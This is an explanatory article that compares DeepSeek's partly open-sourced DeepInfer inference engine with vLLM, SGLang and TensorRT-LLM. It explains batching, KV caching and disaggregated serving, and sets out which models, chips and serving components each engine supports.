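# DeepSeek's DeepInfer compared with vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

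## What does an inference engine do, and what are the four compared here?

An inference engine is software that loads a trained language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, onto chips and schedules the work of answering requests, so that many people can use the model at once. A programmer can also run the weights without an engine, in PyTorch, a library for building and training models. Modular, which sells its own engine, says in *Choosing the right inference framework* that this is often enough for experiments or for one request at a time. An engine becomes more useful when thousands of requests arrive together, because good scheduling lets the same chips answer many times more of them. In a statement reported in Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek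 argues that the engine's efficiency directly determines how much an AI service spends on computing and electricity.

vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM are established engines that anyone can download. The newcomer is DeepInfer, the engine that DeepSeek developed for its own public service from an early copy of vLLM and released in part on 20 October 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*.

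### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes in a long email and asks for a reply. The engine first cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words ("unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful"), and replaces each with its number in the model's fixed vocabulary. In this example, the email and the request come to 1,000 tokens.

The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The attention step scores a token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, explains why prefill suits a GPU (graphics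 processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large models). The engine has the whole prompt from the start, so the chip can process all the tokens in parallel. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

The keys and values of those 1,000 tokens never change afterwards, so the engine stores them for reuse in what is called the KV cache. Kwon and colleagues calculated its size for OPT, a model with 13 billion weights, as 2 lists (key and value) × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes, or about 800 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the email would take up 0.8 gigabytes. Newer designs need far less memory. vLLM's developers estimate that a million-token text in DeepSeek V4 takes up 9.62 gibibytes at the same two bytes per number, or just under 10 kilobytes per token.

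Then decode begins. The model takes in the newest token, computes a query, key and value for that token only, reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache, and produces the next token. This repeats until the model emits an end marker or hits a length limit. Meanwhile, the engine converts each token to text and usually streams it to the user.

### Why decode wastes a chip, and what batching does about it

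Prefill and decode load a chip very differently, as a rough calculation shows. At two bytes per weight, the same 13-billion-weight model fills 26 gigabytes. Suppose the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, reads 2 terabytes per second from it and performs 260 trillion operations per second. These are round numbers, roughly those of Nvidia's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020. Each token needs about two operations per weight, which takes 0.1 milliseconds. Reading all the weights from memory takes 13 milliseconds, however many tokens the chip then processes with them.

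Prefill reads the weights once for all 1,000 tokens, so it spends 13 milliseconds on reading and 100 on arithmetic, which makes arithmetic the limit. Decode has to read the weights again for every token of the answer. Each token takes 13 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.4 to read the cache, but only 0.1 for arithmetic, so memory traffic is the limit and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Real chips never quite reach their peak arithmetic or memory speeds, and very long prompts add arithmetic in the attention step, but these effects are far too small to remove the imbalance.

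The standard remedy is batching. The engine advances many requests by one token in the same step, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Each request still has its own 0.8 gigabytes of cache to read, though, so the step gets longer as the batch grows. On the imaginary chip a step takes 13 milliseconds plus 0.4 for each request:

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second per user | Throughput of the chip (tokens per second) |
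|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 ms | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 17 ms | 59 | 590 |
| 60 | 37 ms | 27 | 1,620 |

The chip costs the same per hour in every row, so going from one request to 60 makes each token about 22 times cheaper. It also cuts each user's speed to a little over a third of the original. An operator choosing a row has to trade lower cost against higher speed.

Throughput, the last column, is the number of tokens that a chip or a whole system processes per second. Tokens per second per user is the speed at which one person's answer appears. It equals 1,000 divided by the milliseconds per token, the formula that LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* uses for single-request decode speed. Time to first token is the delay between a request and the first token of its answer, and is mostly queueing and prefill. Batching does little to shorten it, since a long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units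 busy. If ten 1,000-token prompts reach the imaginary chip together, the last user waits about a second for the first token, compared with a tenth of a second on an idle chip.

How much each measure matters depends on the product. For interactive chat, Modular's guide prioritizes the time to first token and the gap between tokens. For summarizing 100,000 documents overnight, only throughput matters. Published speeds are hard to interpret without knowing which measure they use. In the project news on NVIDIA's *tensorrt-llm 1.2.1* page, one entry from spring 2025 gives over 40,000 tokens per second for Llama 4, a family of models from Meta, and another gives 1,000 tokens per second per user for one model in that family. The larger figure is the total across all users.

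Requests also arrive at unpredictable times and vary in length. If a batch had to finish before the next one could start, short answers would wait for long ones. Engines therefore update the batch after every step, removing finished requests and adding new ones. Kwon and colleagues adopted this method from earlier systems.

### Larger models and many chips

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has about 285 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), which means each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This saves arithmetic but makes batching less effective. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight. A batch of 64 tokens then gives each expert an average of only two tokens to process, so the chip reads many weights for little arithmetic. To run such a model cheaply, an operator needs very large batches, which usually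 require many chips.

Expert parallelism (EP) spreads the experts over several chips; EP64 spreads them over 64. Each chip reads only the weights of its own experts and processes the tokens that all the other chips send to it, so every MoE layer adds network traffic in both directions. Data parallelism (DP) divides the requests among chips that hold copies of the same part of the model. Operators often combine the two. For example, the vLLM developers' sample command for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four GPUs gives each GPU its own requests and its own copy of the attention layers, and splits a single set of experts across the four GPUs.

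Disaggregation means running prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. When they share a chip, one new 1,000-token prompt can delay every other user's next token by 100 milliseconds, nearly as long as three decode steps at a batch size of 60. Engines can reduce this delay by processing the prompt in pieces. Separate groups eliminate it and let the operator tune each group for its bottleneck, but the KV cache must then be sent over the network before decode can start.

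Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. A small draft model, or an extra layer attached to the main one, guesses the next few tokens with little computation. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, and the engine keeps those before the first wrong one. Checking four tokens takes 0.4 milliseconds of arithmetic on the imaginary chip, within a step that lasts 13.4 milliseconds anyway, so the check adds almost no time for a lone user. LMSYS, the non-profit that hosts SGLang, measured about 2.5 accepted tokens per step on DeepSeek V4. In a large batch, the arithmetic units have less idle time, so checking wrong guesses starts to slow the engine down.

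### Where vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM came from

SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) traces vLLM to the Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. vLLM was originally designed to reduce wasted memory. Engines of the time kept each request's KV cache in one continuous block of memory and reserved room for the longest possible answer, because they couldn't know the actual length in advance. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in existing systems held actual tokens. On the imaginary chip, reserving 2,048 tokens for every request would limit the batch to about 32, too few for the bottom row of the table.

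Their fix, PagedAttention, borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. The engine cuts the cache into small blocks of equal size, hands them out only as an answer grows, and records where each one lies. Requests with a common beginning can share blocks. At the same latency, vLLM reached two to four times the throughput of FasterTransformer and Orca, the strongest rivals the paper tested. (That multiple is now a piece of history, since none of today's competitors was in the test.)

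vLLM is now one of six projects under the PyTorch Foundation, as PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reports. vLLM's *Governance Process* names five lead maintainers, Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li of the founding paper among them, and reserves the right to approve code for individuals, never companies. The rule matters because Kwon also co-founded Inferact, a startup that raised $150 million in January 2026 to build a business on vLLM and that employs several of its core maintainers. Development is fast: Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts 1,918 changes merged in June 2026, or 64 a day.

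SGLang's origins overlap with vLLM's. *SGLang* (2023), the project's founding paper, came from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and two other universities, and Ying Sheng, who co-wrote the vLLM paper, now heads RadixArk, a company that helps maintain SGLang. The project began with a focus on programs that call a model repeatedly with prompts that begin with the same text, such as instructions or chat history. Most engines deleted a request's KV cache once the answer was complete, then recomputed the same opening for the next request. But a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so identical openings have identical caches.

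SGLang keeps those caches in a radix tree, where prompts with the same opening share a trunk and split into branches where they start to differ. The engine follows the tree as far as a new prompt matches and runs prefill only on the rest. If 900 of the 1,000 tokens in the email example were a company's standing instructions, already cached from an earlier request, prefill would fall from 100 milliseconds to about 13, the time it takes to read the weights. When memory runs short, the engine deletes the least recently used branch tips first, which protects the shared trunks, and it keeps anything a running request still needs. It can also serve the waiting requests with the longest matches first. The SGLang paper proves this order optimal for a fixed batch of prompts, provided the cache can hold the longest request, but in live use it can leave a request waiting indefinitely. In the paper's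 best result, SGLang reached 6.4 times the throughput of the systems it was tested against.

LMSYS began as a collaboration between several universities in 2023 and became a non-profit in September 2024. Its *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026) reports that over 1,700 people have contributed to SGLang. As with vLLM, investors have funded a company close to the project. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) lists Nvidia and AMD among RadixArk's investors, so Nvidia has a stake in a firm whose main product competes with Nvidia's own engine.

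Nvidia announced TensorRT-LLM on 8 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts new software to boost AI model performance* (2023), and released it to the public that October. Nvidia's *Overview* describes it as a library for compiling and optimizing models, which means translating a model into a program tuned to Nvidia's GPUs before the model is put into use. Nvidia still maintains it and builds it only for its own chips. Developers now write models for it in PyTorch, and Nvidia moved its development to a public GitHub repository in March 2025.

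All three engines use the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the code. LMSYS (2024) confirms this for SGLang and Mintlify's *TensorRT LLM* for Nvidia's engine, and vLLM publishes its code on GitHub under the same license. Open licenses have also helped the founding ideas spread. SGLang has stored its tree in pages since its first paper, and vLLM now reuses shared openings too. SemiAnalysis' *TensorRT-LLM* notes that both other engines include Nvidia's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. For instance, SGLang can use a TensorRT-LLM kernel for the experts when it runs DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips.

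## What did DeepSeek release, and what is missing from it?

DeepSeek considered publishing its engine in April 2025 and decided against it. Riley reports that the software depended on the company's own tools for managing its clusters, and that maintaining a large public project was more than "a small research team focused on developing better models" could take on. The engine had also grown out of an early copy of vLLM. vLLM's developers now merge dozens of changes a day, so an old copy quickly diverges from the original, and outside contributors can't easily move work between the two.

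DeepSeek published parts of its system instead. PyTorchKR's *DeepInfer* (2026), a write-up on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, lists three libraries from early 2025: FlashMLA for attention, DeepEP for communication between experts on different chips, and DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication. DeepSeek also described the system that served its V3 and R1 models. Outsiders had these components but not the program that connected them.

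DeepSeek released DeepInfer on 20 October 2026, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported the next morning. Some reports give the wrong date. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Custom Inference Engine Built on vLLM* treats the 2025 statement as the release. *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, an article dated 29 October 2026 on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, says that DeepInfer came out "yesterday".

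### The October release

DeepInfer is available under the Apache 2.0 license, like the other three engines. It runs one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek had released in September. According to PyTorchKR, the code has two layers. The lower one contains DeepSeek's kernel libraries, including those it had already published. The upper one is the engine itself, which schedules requests, spreads the attention layers and the experts over many chips, and handles speculative decoding. DeepSeek acknowledges drawing on vLLM and taking ideas from SGLang and TensorRT-LLM.

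The engine also supports structured output, which forces an answer into a format the programmer specifies, such as a form with fixed fields. To do this, engines generally check at each decode step which tokens would break the format and rule them out.

DeepInfer also offers a less common feature, batch-invariant inference, which keeps a prompt's output the same however many requests are in the batch. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Kernels often choose the order based on the batch size, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers, and occasionally a different word, on a busy chip than on an idle one. Riley notes that DeepInfer's features for keeping outputs identical work only on Nvidia hardware. SGLang can't yet keep outputs identical for this model. Its deployment guide, *DeepSeek V4 1*,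 says that outputs vary with the batch and that the engine rejects the setting meant to prevent this. DeepInfer therefore has an advantage for anyone who needs to reproduce an experiment exactly.

The release's main limit is that it supports only offline inference, which means running a prepared batch of prompts. A programmer passes the prompts to a Python class called `LLM` and collects the answers. This is enough to score the model on a test or label an archive overnight, but not to run a chatbot, because the repository has no server that accepts users' requests. The only web interface PyTorchKR found in the code is a tool for measuring performance, which is off by default.

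### deepseek-recipe and the format of a prompt

An app sends a model a structured request: a list of messages and their authors, the tools the model may use, and perhaps how long it should reason. The model itself accepts only a row of tokens. Some piece of software has to write the request out as that row, with special tokens marking where each message starts and stops. Afterwards it has to sort the model's output into reasoning, answer and tool calls. (A tool call is the model's request that the app run something, such as a web search.)

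On the same day as DeepInfer, DeepSeek released the component that does this job in its own service, deepseek-recipe. 卜, in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, says that it accepts three widely used request formats: Chat Completions, Responses and Messages. It locates the special tokens, cuts the ordinary text between them into segments and encodes the segments in parallel, which saves time on long prompts. It also sorts the output while the model is still writing. DeepSeek's aim, as Global Times reports it, is for other companies' deployments to behave exactly as its official API does. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other programs send requests.)

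This may sound like a minor convenience. But a model learns from text in one exact format, and small departures can change what it does. The reasoning setting of V4.1-Flash is a good example. The model takes a number from 1 to 100, which the software writes into the start of the conversation as plain text. Users usually choose a word instead, and the engines translate the word differently, as vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* and SGLang's guide show:

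| Word in the request | DeepSeek's API | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| high | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A company that moves its app from DeepSeek's API to vLLM and changes nothing else will therefore get less reasoning at "high". The loss could be noticeable. vLLM cites DeepSeek's finding that settings of 60 to 80 recover most of the accuracy of 100 with well under half the tokens, and 50 is below that range. vLLM's developers took the values from the model's open-source prompt encoder, so the mismatch is not their mistake.

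By default, vLLM has the model reason at 50, while SGLang turns reasoning off. On vLLM, a request with a tight length limit can therefore use up the limit on reasoning and return an empty answer, which the guide warns can be mistaken for a broken model. V4.1 also puts spaces in the tags around tool calls, and SGLang's parser for the older V4 doesn't recognize the new tags. With the wrong parser, the user sees raw markup and the app never runs the tool.

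These mistakes can occur without crashing anything, so an operator could easily blame the model. A shared translator would remove much of that confusion. But deepseek-recipe only converts requests, so to run DeepInfer as a live service, an operator would still have to write the server that receives requests and passes them to the engine.

### The missing KV cache system

DeepSeek lists three parts of its online service that it left out of the release. The first is the system that keeps KV caches after a request ends.

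The public engine manages the cache while a request is running. 雷峰网 describes code that reserves space for the cache before each step and frees that space only after the GPU has finished with it. A live service also needs to store a conversation's cache elsewhere when the GPU memory is needed again, and to find it when the user returns. 卜 reports that DeepSeek's own system keeps agents' caches for three days and chatbots' for seven, in a storage cluster of about 100 pebibytes.

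Without such a system, the answers are still correct, but the engine repeats work. Suppose a coding agent runs for 50 turns, each adding 1,000 tokens to the conversation. If the cache survives between turns, prefill processes 50,000 tokens in all. If it never survives, prefill reprocesses the whole conversation every turn, for a total of 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000, or 1,275,000 tokens. On the imaginary chip from the first section, that takes more than two minutes of arithmetic instead of five seconds. The gap is more serious for agents than for a simple chatbot. According to vLLM (2026), agents are becoming a major source of the engine's traffic, and their long sessions repeatedly reuse the same openings.

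vLLM can move caches to the server's ordinary memory and to disk. Its developers tested this with V4.1-Flash on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, reloading caches three times from memory and three times from disk after a restart. The answers matched those from a fresh start. It was a small test, with text only and prompts far shorter than the model allows, but it covers the basic function that DeepInfer's public code lacks.

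SGLang's version is HiCache, which extends the tree of shared openings beyond the GPU. By default, it copies every page of the cache to ordinary memory as soon as the engine writes it. Operators can instead copy only frequently used pages, or wait until the GPU runs short of space. SGLang can also connect to Mooncake, a separate cache store. HiCache isn't available for this model on AMD's MI355X, where the developers have yet to validate it.

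LMCache is an add-on that runs as a separate cache server next to the engine. Its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* covers the older V4 model and lists it as validated on vLLM, not validated on SGLang, and "supported" on TensorRT-LLM. In the vLLM test, a stored cache cut the time to first token by a factor of 6.6. The model scored 95% on 100 math problems with a freshly computed cache and 96% with a stored one, a difference well within chance. The wording of individual answers could still vary because the expert kernels for that model don't support vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

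### The missing separation of images, prompts and answers

V4.1-Flash accepts images as well as text. A vision encoder, a smaller network in front of the main model, converts each image into at most 1,024 tokens, which become part of the prompt. DeepSeek's service can run image encoding, prefill and decode on three separate groups of machines.

This gap is narrower than the first. DeepSeek says DeepInfer already has most of the engine functions needed for separation, but according to PyTorchKR, it lacks the components that connect the prefill and decode groups. These components have to choose a machine for the prompt, move its KV cache to a decode machine and hand over the request. According to 卜, DeepSeek's service also has software that changes the ratio of prefill to decode machines as traffic shifts. An operator who wants to use DeepInfer this way has to write all of this.

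Without separation, long prompts interrupt other users' answers. This hardly matters for an overnight batch, because nobody is reading the answers as they are generated. Even then, tuning each group separately could raise throughput.

vLLM's developers have verified separate prefill and decode for V4.1-Flash, with four GPUs in each group and the vLLM Router directing requests between them. Those runs were text-only. The guide's option for images spreads the encoder's work over the GPUs that also run the rest of the model, which is simpler than DeepSeek's three-way split.

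SGLang's developers ran 32 prompts on a separated deployment and on a single server, and got identical tokens from both. They also warn that the first request will fail unless the separated deployment's two groups store the KV cache in the same layout. DeepSeek has left work like this to operators. Even when they have all the components, they must match details between the groups that don't come up on a single machine.

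### The missing load balancer

A large service runs many replicas, or copies, of the model and must assign each request to one of them. This is a different problem from balancing work among the experts inside one replica, which DeepInfer's public code does address. Sending requests to each replica in turn works badly because requests differ so much. A 100,000-token prompt would occupy the imaginary chip for at least ten seconds, and a user with a one-line question could wait behind it while another chip sat idle.

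If a conversation's KV cache is on replica A and the load balancer sends the next message to replica B, B has to fetch the cache or process the whole conversation again. A good balancer therefore weighs queue length against cache location, because the replica with the shortest queue is often not the one that holds the cache.

In offline use, a programmer can divide the prompts among replicas by hand, but the lengths of the answers are unknown in advance, so some replicas will finish early and sit idle until the slowest is done. In a live service, the same approach would leave some users with long waits at busy times.

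vLLM and SGLang each have a router for this. SGLang's guide recommends a setting that sends a session back to the replica that already holds its opening. vLLM's router has a similar default, though for one set of tests with V4.1-Flash the developers switched to a fixed rule that assigns requests by a computed code.

Larger systems can use Dynamo, Nvidia's software for directing requests across many engines. In the setup vLLM describes, a small helper program runs beside each engine and connects it to a shared front end. The front end uses each engine's reports of cache changes to choose where to send new prompts. Dynamo can also run prefill and decode on separate engines. The largest V4.1-Flash configuration in vLLM's guide used it to serve 10,888 simultaneous clients on 64 GPUs, with 16 prefill engines of two GPUs each and one decode engine of 32. This was a benchmark on development builds,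 so it doesn't prove that the setup would stay reliable over months of public use. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* records a smaller Dynamo and vLLM setup with eight of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs.

The benefit of a sophisticated load balancer is less certain. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a deployment guide for the older model, notes that where prefill and decode share GPUs, routing by cache across several replicas does not raise throughput per GPU. It advises operators to add independent replicas instead. A small service could probably manage without anything like DeepSeek's balancer, but one with thousands of simultaneous users and separate machines for prefill and decode would have a harder time.

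TensorRT-LLM has its own server, `trtllm-serve`. It can also separate prefill from decode and move caches to ordinary memory. Dynamo works with TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and SGLang. These are general functions, so an operator would still need to check that they work with a particular DeepSeek model.

| Serving function | DeepInfer, public code | vLLM | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server for users' requests | None | Built in | Built in | Built in |
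| KV cache kept outside the GPU | Held back | Memory and disk, or LMCache | HiCache or Mooncake | Memory, or LMCache |
| Separate prefill and decode | Most engine functions, no coordination | Built in, or through Dynamo | Built in, or through Dynamo | Built in, or through Dynamo |
| Balancing between replicas | Held back | vLLM Router or Dynamo | SGLang's router or Dynamo | Dynamo |

### Is DeepInfer "fully open source"?

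DeepSeek says, much as it did in 2025, that its cache and load-balancing components are too closely tied to its internal infrastructure to release, so it published descriptions of their design instead. This is plausible, since code written for one company's storage cluster and network may be of little use to anyone else. The limitation is specific to DeepSeek's code, as vLLM and SGLang offer general versions of the same functions. The published designs can help a skilled team build its own components, but the team still has to write, test and maintain them.

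The cache storage and the balancer were still not fully public on 29 October, according to 雷峰网. It is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek released any of the missing parts between then and early December.

DeepSeek's announcement, quoted by Global Times, refers to "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks". The headline of 卜's article makes a similar claim, but the text says that some components are missing. PyTorchKR states in its title that only offline inference is public.

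It is fair to call DeepInfer "open source" if the phrase refers to the license, which covers the engine's core, code that DeepSeek had kept private for years. The phrase is wrong as a description of the whole system that answers DeepSeek's users, and "partly open source" would be more accurate. That system keeps caches for days, coordinates separate groups of machines and spreads traffic over many replicas, and nobody can reproduce it from the repository alone. DeepSeek has promised to add inference code for future models and further performance work to DeepInfer, but it did not commit in its announcement to publishing the cache system or the load balancer.

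## Which models and chips does each engine run?

The public DeepInfer code runs one model on two chip families. vLLM and SGLang run most open models on chips from five manufacturers. TensorRT-LLM runs many models, but only on Nvidia GPUs.

Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-center GPUs includes the H100 and H200. Its Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300, which become the GB200 and GB300 when Nvidia pairs them with its own CPU. Rubin is its newest generation. AMD's competing chips are the MI300 and MI350 series. Huawei's Ascend range includes the A2 and A3 series, the smaller 310P and the newer 950 family.

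| | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest evidence | 2 December 2026 | October 2026 (July for most of Ascend) | Autumn 2026 | August 2026 |
| Model families | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only | Most open models | DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-OSS, Llama, Mistral, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and others | DeepSeek up to V4, Qwen, Gemma, Kimi, GPT-OSS, Ministral, Nemotron and others |
| V4.1-Flash | Since 20 October 2026 | Since launch in September 2026 | Since launch in September 2026 | No evidence |
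| Nvidia Hopper | No evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes (SM100) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia Rubin | No evidence | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AMD | No evidence | MI300 and MI350 series | Yes, including MI355X | No |
| Huawei Ascend | 950 | A2, A3, 310P and 950, through a plugin | Yes, with tuned settings for A3 | No |
| Other processors | No evidence | Intel GPUs, Google TPUs | Intel GPUs, Google TPUs, ordinary CPUs | No |

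Baseten, which hosts models for customers, ranks vLLM first for both hardware and model support in its chapter *4.3 Inference Engines*. SGLang's entries come largely from the project's own list in *High-Performance Serving Framework for LLMs and Multimodal Models*.

An engine can support a chip without running every model on it. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one Qwen model can run out of memory in TensorRT-LLM on the A100, a chip from the generation before Hopper. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Recipe for DeepSeek R1 on TensorRT LLM* requires Hopper or Blackwell, and the choice of kernels for the experts depends on the chip and the number format of the weights.

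### V4.1-Flash on vLLM and SGLang

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September. By that day, vLLM's developers had prepared a container image, a packaged copy of the engine with everything it needs to run. They then built support into version 0.30.0. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* recommends version 0.31.0 or later, because 0.31.0 fixes a fault in moving KV caches off the GPU.

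LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* announced that SGLang also supported the model from launch day, and reported tests on eight H200s and four GB300s. This first version was a preview image too. SGLang's deployment guide still says that no regular release can run the model, but that is probably out of date, since the notes for version 0.5.22 begin with a speed improvement for V4.1 on the H200.

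DeepInfer became public 40 days after the model. TechNode reported that it runs the 17 October update, called 1017. The update changes only the weights, but DeepSeek measured an increase from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. vLLM now loads the same update by default, although its developers ran their hardware tests on the September weights.

The number of GPUs needed depends mostly on memory. The model's files total 511 gigabytes, more than a third of which is Engram, a pair of lookup tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. Each step reads only a few rows, so both engines can keep the tables in the server's ordinary memory and fetch rows as needed. In LMSYS's test on four GB300s, keeping the tables there made room for 36% more KV cache, and speed stayed about the same.

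| Chip | Fewest GPUs in vLLM's guide | Smallest setup SGLang's developers describe |
|---|---|---|
| B200, B300, GB200 | 2 | Not given |
| GB300 | 1 in a DGX Station, otherwise 2 | 4 |
| H200 | 4 | 8 |
| MI355X | 2 | 2 |
| MI325X | 2 (default 4) | Not given |
| MI300X | 4 | Not given |

SGLang's figures for Nvidia chips are the sizes of test systems, so smaller setups may well work.

With the tables moved out, vLLM needs about 145 gibibytes per GPU for the weights on two GPUs, or 81 on four. An H200 has only about 131, so two are not enough. In a measured run on two MI300Xs, which have 192 gibibytes each, the engine's working memory used up the space left after the weights, leaving it 13.5 gibibytes short before it could store any KV cache.

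The single-GPU setup uses Nvidia's DGX Station, a workstation with one GB300 and 496 gigabytes of ordinary memory. vLLM moves the tables and 60 gibibytes of experts into that memory. One user gets about 90 tokens per second, and 16 simultaneous users share about 420. That is fast enough for a small team to try the model, but anyone running a public service would want the much larger batches described earlier.

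AMD support is less complete than Nvidia support. On Nvidia chips, vLLM can adjust how many drafted tokens it checks, but on AMD it always checks the full block of five. The MI355X and MI325X need a development build because some of their code came too late for version 0.31.0. The MI300X and MI325X lack hardware for the 4-bit arithmetic that V4.1's experts use, so vLLM runs the experts through a substitute kernel. These AMD chips can still serve the model well, but they take more work to set up.

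### Does TensorRT-LLM run V4.1-Flash?

There is no evidence that TensorRT-LLM runs the newer model. The latest release notes available, for a test version from August 2026, predate that model. In them, NVIDIA lists a fault that appears when DeepSeek-V4-Flash shuts down, so the engine could at least run the older model by then. The previous version added support for loading DeepSeek V4 weights in one of NVIDIA's 4-bit formats, but had a fault that could make the larger V4-Pro hang on GB300s when prefill and decode ran separately.

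An engine that runs V4 does not automatically run V4.1, which splits its layers into an encoder and a decoder, shares stored keys and values among layers, and adds the Engram tables. An engine needs new code for each of these changes. Nvidia may have written that code since August, but an operator shouldn't assume so without a successful test.

Nvidia also helps customers run DeepSeek models on the rival engines. In May 2026 it released a preview of Dynamo, its request-routing software, for DeepSeek V4, with containers only for vLLM and SGLang. Nvidia's developer blog explains how to run V4 on both. The company sells the same GPUs whichever engine a customer chooses, so a gap in what TensorRT-LLM supports costs it little.

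### How quickly does a general engine add someone else's model?

MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a useful recent example of a model that has little to do with DeepSeek. On 23 October, the day the model came out, vLLM (2026) announced support for it on Blackwell, Rubin and AMD's MI350 series. As with V4.1-Flash, users at first needed a special image. The developers expected the code to reach vLLM's daily test builds about a week later, after review.

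MiniMax's attention divides the stored tokens into blocks of 128, scores each block and reads only the 16 highest-scoring blocks (2,048 tokens), however long the prompt is. The model also stores its KV cache in a 4-bit format. To handle this, vLLM's developers wrote new, separate attention kernels for Blackwell, Rubin and AMD GPUs.

Other parts of MiniMax's model were already familiar, such as DSpark, the speculative-decoding method that V4.1-Flash also uses to draft tokens. For both models, vLLM also uses versions of two kernels: one combines the experts' arithmetic with the traffic between chips, and the other, on AMD, runs most of a layer in a single launch. This is an advantage of a general engine, because work on one developer's model can shorten the work on the next.

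SGLang adds models at a similar pace. Its *Day-0 Model Support* list of models supported from launch has six entries between 16 April and 14 May 2026, from Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Ant Group's Ling team. Launch-day support almost certainly requires the model's developer to share the design in advance. This favors engines that many people already use, since developers have much more reason to contact vLLM's maintainers than DeepSeek.

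### One repository for Nvidia and Huawei

DeepInfer keeps its code for Nvidia and Ascend chips in one repository. Kernels are the hard part to share, because a kernel written for an Nvidia GPU won't run on an Ascend chip, which has different arithmetic units, memory layout and programming tools. DeepSeek therefore needed a second set of kernels for Ascend.

On 30 September, three weeks before DeepInfer, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its kernel libraries, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). They include DeepGEMM, FlashMLA and DeepEP, which have the same names as the three libraries it released for Nvidia chips in early 2025.

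The shared names suggest how one code tree can serve both platforms. The upper layer of the engine schedules requests and places their caches, and neither task has to depend on the make of the chip. When it needs a matrix multiplied, it can call DeepGEMM, and each platform's build supplies the matching version. In practice the upper layer is rarely fully independent of the chip, because a good schedule depends on how long each kernel takes and how fast the chips exchange data.

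On Nvidia hardware, DeepInfer requires SM100 chips, which ifeng identifies as the B200 and GB200. Nvidia uses a separate code, SM103, for the B300 and GB300, so DeepInfer may not run on those. The requirement was still in place on 2 December, and there is no evidence of a finished version for Hopper chips such as the H200. Someone with H200s who wants to run V4.1-Flash therefore needs vLLM or SGLang.

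DeepSeek may have chosen its chips because of the number formats they support. The weights of V4.1's experts are in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that Blackwell, unlike Hopper, can multiply directly. The Ascend 950 also supports it. By starting with these two families, DeepSeek could avoid writing slower substitutes for older hardware, though it has not given this as its reason.

### What the December release added

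On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the Ascend code it uses in its own service. DeepSeek's statement lists improvements to the main kernels, communication between chips, memory management, the order of steps in inference and task scheduling. These improvements cover both layers of the engine.

The new version differs from October's in its tuning and in the evidence that it works well. Code can produce correct answers on a chip while leaving most of the chip's arithmetic units idle, as the batching example showed. DeepSeek says the new version already handles a lot of user traffic, and it published operating figures from Ascend 950DT machines as evidence. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) adds that those figures come from a two-hour snapshot in which most input tokens were already cached.

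DeepSeek describes the release as the full source code, but its statement doesn't mention the long-term cache store or the load balancer, so a team that installs the code shouldn't expect the same results without building those parts.

### Are the two platforms equals?

The October announcement listed Nvidia and Ascend together, and both could run the model, but Ascend was behind in other respects. The benchmarks published that month all ran on Nvidia chips, so Ascend owners had no speeds for comparison. The features that keep outputs identical between runs also worked only on Nvidia, and DeepSeek's December statement does not list them among the additions.

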